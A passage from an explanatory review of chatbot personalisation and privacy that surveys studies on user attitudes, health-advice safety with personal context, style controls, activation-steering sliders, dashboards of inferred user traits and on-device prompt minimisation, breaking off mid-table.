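On average, people were willing to let a chatbot use what they had already told it, but not data from other parts of their lives. The $200 subscription made little difference. This reluctance is awkward for companies that want to connect chatbots to email and other apps, although people might answer differently if a specific feature, such as finding a lost booking, needed the access.

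Most participants (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. People can be concerned about sensitive information and still share it, as patients do with doctors, although Tran and colleagues describe these results as a gap between concern and behaviour.

Tran and colleagues tested what makes sharing acceptable by showing each participant 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to an outside organisation. Of the factors the scenarios varied, consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details detectably affected how appropriate participants found the sharing, while the recipient, its country, the purpose and the type of conversation did not. Leaving users uninformed, for example, lowered the score by 4.15 points out of 100, but sending the data to a hospital rather than a technology company made no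 detectable difference.

Contextual integrity would predict that the recipient and purpose matter a good deal. They may have mattered less here because participants objected to almost any outsider reading their chats. Even when a hospital received anonymised conversations with the user's consent, the estimated score was only about 41. Participants may also have paid less attention to each detail because seven details changed at once. Either way, the scenarios are better evidence about passing chats to others than about a chatbot reusing them to answer the same person.

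#### Memories for forty cents

In a field study, Wang and colleagues asked 238 ChatGPT users who had something stored in memory to share it, and offered a randomly chosen half an extra $0.40. Of those not offered the extra payment, 21% agreed, compared with 44% of those who were. Everyone had to look at their memories to complete the study anyway, so the effort of finding them probably doesn't explain why many refused. The shared memories included detailed health histories, illegal drug use and information about friends' children.

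Wang and colleagues see this as the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give up sensitive data for very little. That reading is plausible, but over half refused the money, and those who accepted may have had less to hide. They were also giving the data to university researchers for a study they had chosen to join, so accepting 40 cents doesn't mean they would sell the same information to an advertiser. *Personalization Double Binds* leaves the payment experiment out of its main text.

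Many people have never decided whether to accept a profile. In the same study, 68% of ChatGPT participants hadn't known that its memory existed, including 55% of those whose memory already had something in it. After looking at their memories, 91% said they would use the feature in future. By the end of the study, after they had also seen personalised answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Some of this drop may be because everyone had been told to switch personalisation on for the study, and some participants wanted their old settings back. Still, the size of the drop suggests that people's first answers are a weak guide to what they will accept once they see how the feature works.

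### Does personal background make advice safer?

Personalisation could still bring large benefits when an answer depends on personal facts. Neither PRISM-X nor the DeepMind trial tested recipes for people with allergies or exercise plans for people recovering from surgery.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much such facts affect the safety of advice. The study put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients, each with 14 details such as income and debts. OpenAI's o3 model then scored every answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without seeing the client's profile and once with it. For the most vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

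*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found a similar effect in real conversations. The study collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and identified 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, the person's earlier chats had revealed lasting facts relevant to their health, such as a chronic illness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers with and without those facts.

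About one in four conversations that looked safe in isolation became high-risk when Gemini was given the user's background. The change was largest for fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer, recent surgery or an eating disorder. Only 6% to 10% of the conversations that had looked high-risk became low-risk with that background.

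These are the best arguments for giving chatbots personal information, but both studies used language models to judge the answers. A judge model given a list of someone's illnesses may be biased towards finding answers dangerous, which would inflate the difference. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their judge's scores against experts' ratings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella matched every high-risk rating in a sample to a specific fault in the answer, but only one of them did the matching, and they had no data on whether anyone came to harm.

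### A stored profile or a fact supplied when needed?

As with the peanut allergy, a chatbot's need for a fact doesn't settle whether the company should store it. A woman with a stomach ulcer who asks for a fasting plan could mention the ulcer in her question, or the chatbot could ask about medical conditions before it answers. Either would give the model the same fact as a profile would.

Kempermann and colleagues tested the effect of mentioning such facts by adding one, three or five details from the client's profile to the question. For the most vulnerable clients, the average safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, without any stored profile. Scores with and without the full profile still differed by about a point. This gap may be due to the missing details, which would favour a fuller profile, or to the models' poor use of the details they had. The experiment can't show which, because the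 models never received all 14 details.

Users may be fairly good at choosing what to mention. Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 chatbot users per topic to rank the details they would be most likely to include, then compared their rankings with the professionals' rankings by relevance to safety. For health questions, the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 details. But these users were answering a survey, and someone who thinks of fasting as a way to lose weight may not connect it with her ulcer.

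The strongest argument for storing user data is that memory can supply a fact when the user doesn't realise it matters. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on long-term AI support for mental health, cites Zaman and Hoque's finding that accumulated memory could help ChatGPT give effective health advice, particularly to women who faced long waits for care.

A chatbot that has information about a user may not use it to protect them. In most of the harmful conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the person had already mentioned the relevant problem, either earlier in the same conversation or in a previous one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to what people had told it, but it didn't add the warnings or referrals to a doctor that their condition called for. A stored profile would have added nothing when the person had already mentioned the problem in the same conversation.

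The previous conversations are harder to interpret because the data go back to December 2022, well before ChatGPT had a memory feature. In many cases the model could not have seen what the user had said in an earlier chat. The study shows that the information existed in the user's history, but not how often ChatGPT had access to it and didn't use it, so it can't be used to estimate how much safer a better memory would make people.

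*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for user-specific safety, also points to how models use information. It proposes having the model reason step by step before answering, which requires no additional data about the user. If a model recommends fasting even with the word "ulcer" in its context window, storing the user's whole medical history is unlikely to prevent that.

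Storing health information can also be dangerous because health changes. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful uses of memory, includes cases where an assistant reuses old health advice after the user has become pregnant, grown older or developed a new condition. In other cases, the assistant relies on a record of earlier, harmless symptoms to play down a new and more serious episode. A user who states her condition when she asks is more likely to give current facts.

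A chatbot could avoid many of these problems by first asking a question such as "Do you have any medical conditions, or take any medicines?" This would reveal the ulcer even if the woman hadn't thought to mention it, and her answer could be deleted when the conversation ends. None of these studies compared that approach with a stored profile, so they don't show which is safer. Asking every time would annoy people, and some would skip the question or answer it carelessly.

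It would also fail when someone is unlikely to repeat what they once disclosed. A man who told a chatbot in March that he had thought about suicide may not mention it in June when he asks about sleeping pills, even if the chatbot asks about his health. That fact, if stored, could prevent serious harm, but it is also among the most damaging to expose. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge this conflict and suggest profiles that expire or stay on the user's device.

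The evidence also gives little support for storing everything. The profiles in the study could include a person's finances and family situation as well as their illnesses, but a chatbot needs to know only about the woman's ulcer to warn her against fasting.

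## How can users adjust a chatbot without giving it a profile?

A user who wants shorter or friendlier answers can often choose that style from a menu. ChatGPT's "Base style and tone" setting has a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI illustrates them with sample answers. When asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT in the Efficient style says yes and explains how in three sentences, while in the Cynical style it adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks.

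Since December 2025, users have also been able to adjust individual traits, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the settings More, Default and Less. Choosing less warmth should make an answer more neutral without making it shorter or less complete.

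These menus work alongside memory. A saved memory can override the chosen style, so a user who picks Quirky may see little of it if ChatGPT has stored her preference for serious answers. To avoid a profile, she also has to turn memory off.

According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the company is removing Claude's style menu along with the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles. Styles that users wrote themselves become skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. These are off by default, and users apply one by typing a command such as "/concise-pirate-style". Users can also describe the style they want in their general instructions to Claude. This takes more effort than choosing from a menu and is riskier for privacy, because users can type sensitive details, such as a diagnosis, into a blank text box.

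### Reading levels

A reading-level control affects the content of an answer more than a tone setting does. In Microsoft's *Modify*, a tool that rewrites texts for learners, the user chooses a level and lists key terms to keep even if they are too hard for that level. The tool can add a glossary of those terms. The user doesn't have to say whether the reader is a child, is learning English or has a learning disability.

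These controls are not very precise. Reviewing earlier studies, *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports that language models can move a text towards a requested reading level but often miss it, and often change the meaning. This matters most for medical answers. *RephQA* (2025), a benchmark for public-health questions, measures reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

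grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula measures only the lengths of words and sentences. "Take one tablet with food unless you have kidney disease" scores 4.8, while "Take one tablet with food" scores 0.5. A model asked for plain words could therefore reach a low target by deleting a warning the user needs. For this reason, *RephQA* also checks whether the simplified answers are still accurate. Checking the rewritten text in this way requires no information about the user.

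### How much do settings reveal?

Settings are data too, and it is possible to calculate roughly how far they narrow down who someone is. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates into two equal groups. Suppose a chatbot has seven controls with three positions each:

3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and log₂ 2,187 ≈ 11.1 bits

Identifying one person among eight billion takes log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9 bits of information. If all combinations were equally common, about 3.7 million people worldwide would share each one.

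| | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's four characteristics | 81 | 6.3 |
| The same, plus its seven base styles | 567 | 9.1 |
| Seven three-level controls | 2,187 | 11.1 |
| One person in an office of 200 | 200 | 7.6 |
| One person among eight billion | 8,000,000,000 | 32.9 |

Eleven bits can be enough to identify someone when an observer already knows something else about them. For example, an employer with 200 staff might have a set of their chats with the names removed but the seven settings attached. If all combinations of settings were equally common, there would be a 91% chance that none of an employee's colleagues shared hers. Anyone who had seen her settings screen could then probably pick out her chats. Bits from different sources add up in full only if the facts are unrelated. A large-type setting adds less information if the observer already knows that the user is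 85.

In practice, some combinations of settings are more common than others, because many people never change a setting. A combination used by a share s of users reveals log₂(1/s) bits of information about each of them. If 80% of users keep all the defaults, their settings reveal 0.3 bits about each of them, while a combination chosen by one user in 100,000 reveals 16.6 bits. The people who adjust a chatbot most carefully are therefore the easiest to recognise by their settings.

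Bits measure how easily an observer can identify someone, not how much harm the information could do. Even a single setting can hint at a disability. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users have dyslexia, and that 20 of them choose "short sentences, plain words", along with 95 of the other 950. Someone who uses the setting has a 17% chance of having dyslexia, compared with 5% for users overall. The hint is much stronger when few other people want the setting. If 4 of the 5 blind users in a group of 1,000 choose "format for a screen reader" and only one sighted user does, 80% of the people using it are blind. These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer should prefer controls that appeal to many kinds of people, and label a control "wider spacing" instead of "dyslexia mode".

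### Stating a need without the reason

When a chatbot has no suitable menu item, the user can write an instruction. She can often state what she needs without saying why, as in the earlier dyslexia example.

| Trait | Need | What the need still suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I have ADHD" | "Give me one step at a time" | Very little |
| "I lost my job" | "Keep dinners under £2 a head" | A tight budget, but not its cause |
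| "I'm a recovering alcoholic" | "No alcohol in recipes" | Addiction, faith, pregnancy, medication or taste |
| "I use a wheelchair" | "Step-free routes only" | A mobility problem, or a pram |

An instruction covers only the situations its author thought of. A chatbot told "no alcohol in recipes" may still suggest a wine tasting for a user's birthday. The user could add "or in outings", but by the third or fourth such instruction, they have more or less told the chatbot the reason. For some tasks, the chatbot needs the fact itself, such as a peanut allergy.

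*From Prompting to Partnering* (Thu and Kocaballi, 2025), a small design study of ChatGPT, states that interface-level personalisation "typically requires less sensitive personal data", although the researchers did not measure this. They designed a panel with controls for tone, length and temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), and six people tried a mock-up of it while writing an email about a project meeting. Participants liked being able to change the tone of an answer after seeing it, and three wanted separate settings for different chats or kinds of conversation. Separate settings would also help privacy a little, because an instruction written for one project wouldn't carry over to the others.

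In interviews before the mock-up existed, the same participants in Thu and Kocaballi's study strongly supported profiles that stored details such as profession, skill level and dietary restrictions. One who asked ChatGPT about health and fitness was tired of repeating his goals and limits in every prompt. A saved instruction such as "no exercises that load the knee" would spare him the repetition without storing his medical history, but he would have to remember to keep it accurate, for example by deleting it once his knee recovered.

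### Questions for one task

A chatbot can also ask for the details it needs without storing them after the task, as with the earlier question about medical conditions. For a weekend trip, a user might enter her budget, dates and any need for step-free access in a short form, and the software would delete her answers once the model had planned the trip. She still discloses personal information, but only for the purpose she had in mind, which fits contextual integrity better than a permanent record does.

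Microsoft's design guidance recommends asking for the minimum information needed, considering whether the questions can be optional, and letting people continue without finishing them. It also warns that answering questions can become a burden. In Thu and Kocaballi's mock-up, ChatGPT asked questions to help people think through their requests. One participant said this reduced the load on the user, while another worried about getting too many questions.

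The provider has to discard the user's answers, and she can't see whether it does. If memory is on, her answers may end up in her profile, and the form will have made profiling more efficient by collecting accurate facts in a tidy format. A temporary chat is safer, although the provider may still keep it for a limited time.

Software can also start from a category that the user picks. *Personal Data-Less Personalized Software Applications* (2024) illustrates this with a home energy management system. Such a system could learn a household's habits from detailed meter readings, which show when people wake up, go out and come home. Instead, the householder first chooses a persona, a generic category of people who need similar things from the software. She gets a version suited to that group without sharing any sensitive data, and shares her own data only if she wants finer adjustments.

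This reverses the usual order, in which software collects data first and the user learns later whether it was worth it. However, the evidence is a single design case, and heating a house is a much narrower job than answering any question a person might type. A chatbot would need far more personas, or different ones for each kind of task. Some personas, such as "pensioner on a low income", would themselves be sensitive.

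### When users don't know what to ask for

These controls only work if people use them, and many don't. *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making* (Alves, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons. Adjusting an interface by hand requires no collection of personal data and gives people a stronger sense of control, but it takes effort, the benefit is often unclear, and people may not know what they need. The researchers showed 12 people mock-ups of software that analyses a user's clicks to find improvements to their screen layout. Most could spot improvements from the click data alone, but they preferred to have the software suggest them. Making manual adjustment easier this way can bring back the monitoring it was supposed to avoid.

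A chatbot may be able to adapt to users without monitoring them by asking questions at the right moment. Some chatbots can now write a small working program on request, such as a trip planner with a map and a budget. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents DITTO, a system that generates pages of this kind and then lists the decisions the user never specified, such as the order of a list or an assumed weekly budget. DITTO discards decisions that have an obvious conventional answer. For each of the others, it marks the relevant part of the page with a question, a set of alternatives or an empty slot, and removes the mark once the user responds.

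Twelve people used DITTO for three tasks each and acted on 139 of the 330 marks they saw (42%). They said that 63% of 169 preferences had emerged only when they saw the mark. One participant said she would probably have been satisfied with the original page if she hadn't seen the alternatives. This suggests that a settings page people fill in once will miss many preferences, however willing they are to fill it in. A profile would also have trouble with these preferences because users can't have stated what they hadn't yet thought about, though software might predict some of them from past behaviour.

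Users' layout choices rarely carried over between tasks. One person chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next. This is weak evidence, because the study contained only six pairs of choices similar enough to compare. But if layout preferences do depend on the page, a company would gain little by storing them.

People were more consistent in how they wanted the system to ask questions. Kim and colleagues therefore had three of them use DITTO for several more days while it built a profile of preferences such as how often and how prominently each person wanted to be asked. All three recognised themselves in the profile and preferred to adjust it with sliders. A record that someone likes frequent questions is far less sensitive than a medical history, but it is still a profile learned partly from behaviour, even though the project was meant to let users speak for themselves.

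The experiment had no comparison group using ordinary generated pages, so it can't show that the questions led to better pages. A high response rate also doesn't prove that the questions were good. People rated the marks they ignored just as welcome as the ones they used, and one participant asked for "better questions, not more questions".

### Sliders and activation steering

Some preferences are a matter of degree. A user may want restaurants that are fairly cheap but not the cheapest, and "fairly" is vague in a prompt. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users could express such preferences with sliders that change the numbers inside the model as it generates text.

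The method is called activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Steering adds another list to it:

h′ = h + αv

- **h** is the original list of activations.
- **v** is the steering vector, a direction that corresponds to a trait such as "luxury".
- **α** is the strength, which the slider controls.

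If h were (1.0, 2.0) and v were (0.5, −0.25), setting α to 2 would give (2.0, 1.5). Setting it to −2 would give (0.0, 2.5), which pushes the answer towards the opposite trait, "budget". In a real model, h and v each have thousands of numbers. Changing α doesn't change the model's weights.

To find v, Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers that would suit people who like luxury and others that would suit people on a budget. They ran both sets through the model they wanted to steer and recorded the activations. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each number in h when it estimates which set a text belongs to:

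P(luxury) = σ(v·h + b)

Here v·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The learned weights are also the steering vector. Adding αv to h raises v·h by α times the squared length of v, so a positive α moves the text towards what the probe classifies as luxury.

The developer can calculate v once for everybody, without data from any user, and each user supplies only α. But steering requires access to the model's activations, so customers can't add it to a closed model like ChatGPT themselves. Bo and colleagues tested five open models, the largest with 9 billion weights. Stronger steering generally produced more of the chosen trait, but text quality fell sharply beyond a range that differed between models.

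#### Three ways to set the slider

Fourteen people in the United States and Canada then tried four chatbots, one each for buying gifts, planning a holiday, choosing restaurants and finding recipes. Each task had one adjustable trait, which for gifts ranged from budget to luxury.

- **SELECT** had a slider from −100 to 100 that people could move at any time.
- **CALIBRATE** showed pairs of answers before the conversation, written with different values of α, and used people's choices to settle on a value.
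- **LEARN** had nothing to move. The software judged from each message whether the person was dissatisfied, and changed α by itself.
- **PROMPT** was the same chatbot without steering.

Participants first rated their preferences from 1 to 10. The researchers scored each answer by how similar it was to real Yelp reviews of, for example, expensive and cheap places. They then calculated how closely the answers followed participants' stated preferences, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

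| Chatbot | Match between answers and stated preference | People who were likeliest to use it again |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 0.46 | 6 |
| CALIBRATE | 0.59 | 3 |
| LEARN | 0.26 (not significant) | 5 |
| PROMPT | 0.11 (not significant) | 0 |

CALIBRATE's high score is weaker evidence for steering than it appears, because the strength it chose was almost unrelated to what the answers expressed (0.04). Some of the match came from participants' typed corrections. In one case, CALIBRATE wrongly inferred that a participant wanted cheap gifts, and the participant kept asking for "reputable or designer options" until the answers improved. SELECT is better evidence for sliders, because its answers followed both the slider (0.54) and people's stated preferences.

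With only 14 people, a correlation of 0.46 could easily arise by chance. The paper reports a much smaller probability of this, apparently because it counts each turn of a conversation as a separate observation, even though turns by the same person are likely to be similar. Participants rated none of the three designs significantly above the ordinary chatbot for satisfaction, control or likelihood of use. Everyone's favourite was one of the steered chatbots, but they disagreed about which. Some wanted to control the slider, while others found it easier to complain and have LEARN adjust the chatbot.

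#### A visible control can still profile

LEARN displayed its current estimate on the screen, for example "40% budget", which makes it look like a setting. But the number was an inference about the user. In simplified form, the software updated it after every message like this:

new α = old α + step × dissatisfaction × direction

If someone wrote that the suggested gifts were too expensive, LEARN moved towards "budget". Like the self-moving slider described earlier, this is model-level personalisation, so an on-screen control doesn't by itself reduce profiling. One participant said the percentage "felt judgy", and two wanted to edit what the chatbot had learned.

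Bo and colleagues consider steering better for privacy because the vectors and strengths contain no personally identifiable data. That is fair for a single number that someone sets and later resets. But they also propose representing each user by a stored set of strengths, and the traits they tested included budget versus luxury and suitability for children. Storing "75% budget" and "90% child-friendly" under a named account begins to reveal information about the user's family and finances.

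### Seeing the model's guesses

Even if a user sets everything by hand and turns memory off, a chatbot may still shape its answers around traits it infers from ordinary text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chat that shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

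The estimates come from linear probes, like those used to find steering vectors. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users with assigned traits, then trained the probes on a Llama 2 model's activations as it processed the text. During a real chat, the software adds a hidden unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and the probe reads the activations at the end.

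The user can also change a guess. If she pins "male" at 100%, the software adds the corresponding vector to the model's activations and generates the answer again. For this step, Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on the end of the user's message, because those changed the answers more reliably. In tests with 30 questions per trait, GPT-4 correctly matched paired answers to the settings that produced them in 93% to 100% of cases.

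Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, TalkTuner's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the guesses were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). The researchers didn't ask about participants' socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check TalkTuner's guesses about it.

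Changing the chatbot's guesses about the user exposed some troubling behaviour, though no stored profile was involved. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A participant who made the same change while planning ten days in the Maldives got an eight-day trip. Three people noticed more detailed answers when they set their gender to male, and one woman said she was sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile.

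Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to have the controls (6.0). But five said it was uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy, some because a company might use the guesses for advertising. One participant said that if the guesses were always there, she would rather see and adjust them than have them hidden.

TalkTuner offers more transparency than privacy. A user who corrects the model's wrong guess about her age replaces an uncertain inference with a confirmed fact, which the provider could store. She could set a false value instead, but then she would get answers suited to someone else. The dashboard covers only four traits in one model from 2023, so it wouldn't show whether a model had also made guesses about her health or religion. Chen and colleagues did not test whether using the dashboard reduced what a provider could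 learn about someone.

### The missing comparison with profiles

None of these studies compared user-set controls with a profile-based chatbot. Bo and colleagues compared their controls with a chatbot that people could adjust only by typing, which they call a relatively weak baseline. TalkTuner compared the same chatbot with and without a dashboard. DITTO had no comparison, and Thu and Kocaballi's panel wasn't connected to a working model. PRISM-X tested personalised models but gave people no settings to adjust.

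A fair experiment would give people the same tasks with two versions of one model, one with well-designed controls and the other with a profile. For some tasks, such as explaining a tax form, a style setting should be enough. For others, such as planning meals around an allergy, the model would need a fact about the user. Researchers would need to record the quality of the answers, how much time people spent on the controls, how many left the defaults alone, and what each system held about them at the end. The trial would have to last for weeks, because adjusting settings takes the most effort at the start, while a profile may become more useful and more revealing as it grows.

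## How can users reveal less in what they type?

A user who turns memory off and sets every style control by hand still sends the provider whatever she types. Software on her device can edit the message first, so the provider receives little more than the answer requires. This editing can also protect the people she writes about, who have no control over her settings.

### Editing one message, step by step

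Suppose a user types:

> I'm Priya Nair, 34, a nurse at Eastmoor Hospital. I have epilepsy and take lamotrigine. Write an email asking my manager, Tom Hale, to take me off night shifts in March.

The software first finds the sensitive details. A simple detector searches for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number, while a language model can also pick out a diagnosis. The software then checks whether the email needs each detail and decides what to do with it.

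| Detail | Does the email need it? | Action | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair | As a signature | Replace, restore later | PERSON-A |
| 34 | No | Remove | Nothing |
| Nurse at Eastmoor Hospital | Only the job | Generalise | "a nurse" |
| Epilepsy | Only that there is a medical reason | Generalise | "a health condition" |
| Lamotrigine | No | Remove | Nothing |
| Tom Hale | As a greeting | Replace, restore later | PERSON-B |
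| March | Yes | Keep | "March" |

The provider receives "I'm PERSON-A, a nurse with a health condition. Write an email asking my manager, PERSON-B, to take me off night shifts in March." When the draft comes back, the software swaps in the real names from a list that never leaves the device. It doesn't change "a health condition" back to "epilepsy", because that would tell the nurse's manager the diagnosis. The nurse can add it herself if she wants him to know.

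Restoring the names takes only a search and replace. *PAAC* (2026), a system that divides work between a device and the cloud, does this without a language model. Systems that rewrite the whole message need a local model to interpret the answer as well, which takes more computing and can lose information.

The edited message still reveals something. *PromptGraph* (2026) distinguishes between the risk that a provider recovers a hidden value and the risk that it infers what kind of fact is missing. A health condition that rules out night shifts might be epilepsy, but many other conditions would fit. If the software had removed "epilepsy" but left "lamotrigine", a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, the diagnosis would have been much easier to guess. If Priya is logged in, the provider probably has her name already, so hiding her diagnosis protects her more than hiding her name.

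### How much does a good answer need?

If Priya asks whether lamotrigine could be making her tired, she has to name the drug. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of a detail depends on the request in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive details each, removed one detail at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the prompt with and without it. They then compared the two answers using a reward model, a program trained to score answers.

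When the user wanted a task carried out, removing details about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, but removing health details raised it by 0.19. Replacing a health detail with an invented one scored 14.04 points lower than removing it, because the model's reasoning then relied on a false fact. In personal conversations, replacing a health detail scored 1.64 points higher than removing it, because the invented detail kept the tone sympathetic. The points have no natural unit, and the 1,920 details were spread across 42 combinations of request and information, an average of 46 each, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

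Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, looked for the least a person could disclose and still get a good answer. In simplified form, they solved this problem for each message:

maximise privacy(x, a), provided that quality(x, a) ≥ γ

Here x is the message, a records whether each detail is kept, generalised or removed, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. Removing a detail means replacing it with a label, which the software can swap for the original detail in the answer. A message with five details has 3⁵ = 243 possible versions. The search starts with the most private version and restores detail one step at a time until the answer's quality reaches γ.

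The researchers ran this search on 315 everyday chat messages and 218 medical and legal multiple-choice questions, all containing personal details such as names, places or occupations.

| Model answering | Removed (chats) | Generalised (chats) | Kept (chats) | Kept (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
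| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 56.2% |

The stronger models generally needed less detail from users. This helps privacy because people usually reach the strongest models through a company's servers, while they can run a very small one at home. The smallest model may have done poorly partly because its answers get worse after any change in wording, whether or not the detail mattered.

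Removing details also protected them fairly well from being recovered. Two other models, used to guess the hidden details from the edited chats, recovered 5% to 8% of the removed ones and 12% to 15% of the generalised ones.

The search can't serve as a privacy tool because it compares each chat answer with the answer to the full message, which requires sending the provider everything. A practical tool would have to predict which details are needed. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to do this in one attempt, the models mostly disclosed more than the GPT-5 benchmark required, often generalising a detail they could have removed.

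### A privacy panel in a simulated ChatGPT

Software can also leave these decisions to the user. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a panel that appears when someone presses send, before the message leaves the browser. Ten computer science students at an American university used a copy of ChatGPT's interface, connected to GPT-4o, first without the panel and then with it one to four days later. The tasks included summarising emails and searching contracts. The researchers had planted personal details in these documents and didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

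The panel listed any names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth in the message. Students could replace each one with a label or a fake value, and could make addresses and birth dates vaguer. The panel also had shortcuts to the training opt-out and the memory switch, answers to common privacy questions, and a button to send the message anyway. The researchers left health and financial details off the list to see whether anyone would look for them.

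Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none of the ten masked any details. With the panel, eight anonymised at least some of the details it flagged, while the other two sent them all unchanged. Four students also began cutting some details by hand before sending.

Only one student searched for sensitive details that the panel didn't flag. Four others noticed unflagged details, such as a bank account number, or suspected there were more, but did nothing about them. This matters more than the panel's success with names, because real software will miss some details too.

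Students mostly kept details that they thought the chatbot needed, but convenience also mattered. One student avoided fake names because he would have to correct them in the answer. Restoring the real names automatically would have spared him this work. The panel also gave everyone in a document the same fake name, which made it hard to tell people apart.

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), the same researchers examined what the students had learned. They asked the students how someone could protect sensitive information when using ChatGPT, at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after. Three of the ten students mentioned masking individual details before the sessions, and all ten did afterwards. In the later answers, only two mentioned making details vaguer, two mentioned turning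 memory off, and one mentioned opting out of training.

The surveys measured what students could recall, not what they did later in their own chats. The study had no comparison group, and all the students used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. They had also answered a survey about the panel soon after using it, which probably helped them remember it. The results are good evidence that a timely prompt gets people's attention, but they can't show whether the effect lasts.

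### Warning about what a chatbot may remember

A chatbot can store a revealing memory from a message that contains no name or number. Dash and colleagues developed a tool called Attribution Shield alongside their study of ChatGPT's memories. It predicts what the chatbot might store from a message, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a different wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The rewrite asks for the same advice without stating that the user smokes.

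The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 real messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. They used two versions of the tool, one trained further on users' data and one given ten examples in its prompt. In GPT-4o's ratings, 94.4% of the first version's suggestions and 100% of the second's connected the user less closely to the subject. Two of the researchers judged that the answers remained useful in 87% of cases with the first version and 91% with the second.

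Rewording a prompt can remove facts needed to answer it. In one example, a woman describes her symptoms and a high blood-sugar result. The fine-tuned model suggests asking whether the user could have diabetes, given "their personal data and symptoms", but leaves out the symptoms.

The provider still learns that someone using this account asked about quitting cannabis. The reworded question is weaker evidence that the user smokes, since she might be asking for a friend, but an advertiser or insurer might not care about the difference. The test also compared only wordings and did not check whether ChatGPT stored fewer sensitive memories, so it is better evidence that people can ask less personal questions than that doing so keeps facts out of a profile.

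### Letting a local model do the rewriting

People differ in what they want to hide. A user might be happy to mention her children but not her religion, and a fixed list of identifiers can't reflect this. *Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025) lets users state such rules in plain language. The rules form a "privacy profile" that describes what to share with the provider, who never sees the profile itself.

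A small model on the user's device or another trusted machine rewrites the message to fit the rules, then checks the result. If the new version passes, the software sends it to a stronger external model, and the small model combines the reply with the private details. If it fails, the small model answers alone and nothing leaves the trusted machine.

The study used real chatbot messages. The researchers randomly chose which details to protect, and a language model then wrote the rules. GPT-4o was the outside model. An answer counted as a success if another model judged it at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original message.

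| Who edits the message | Protected details leaked | Successful answers |
|---|---|---|
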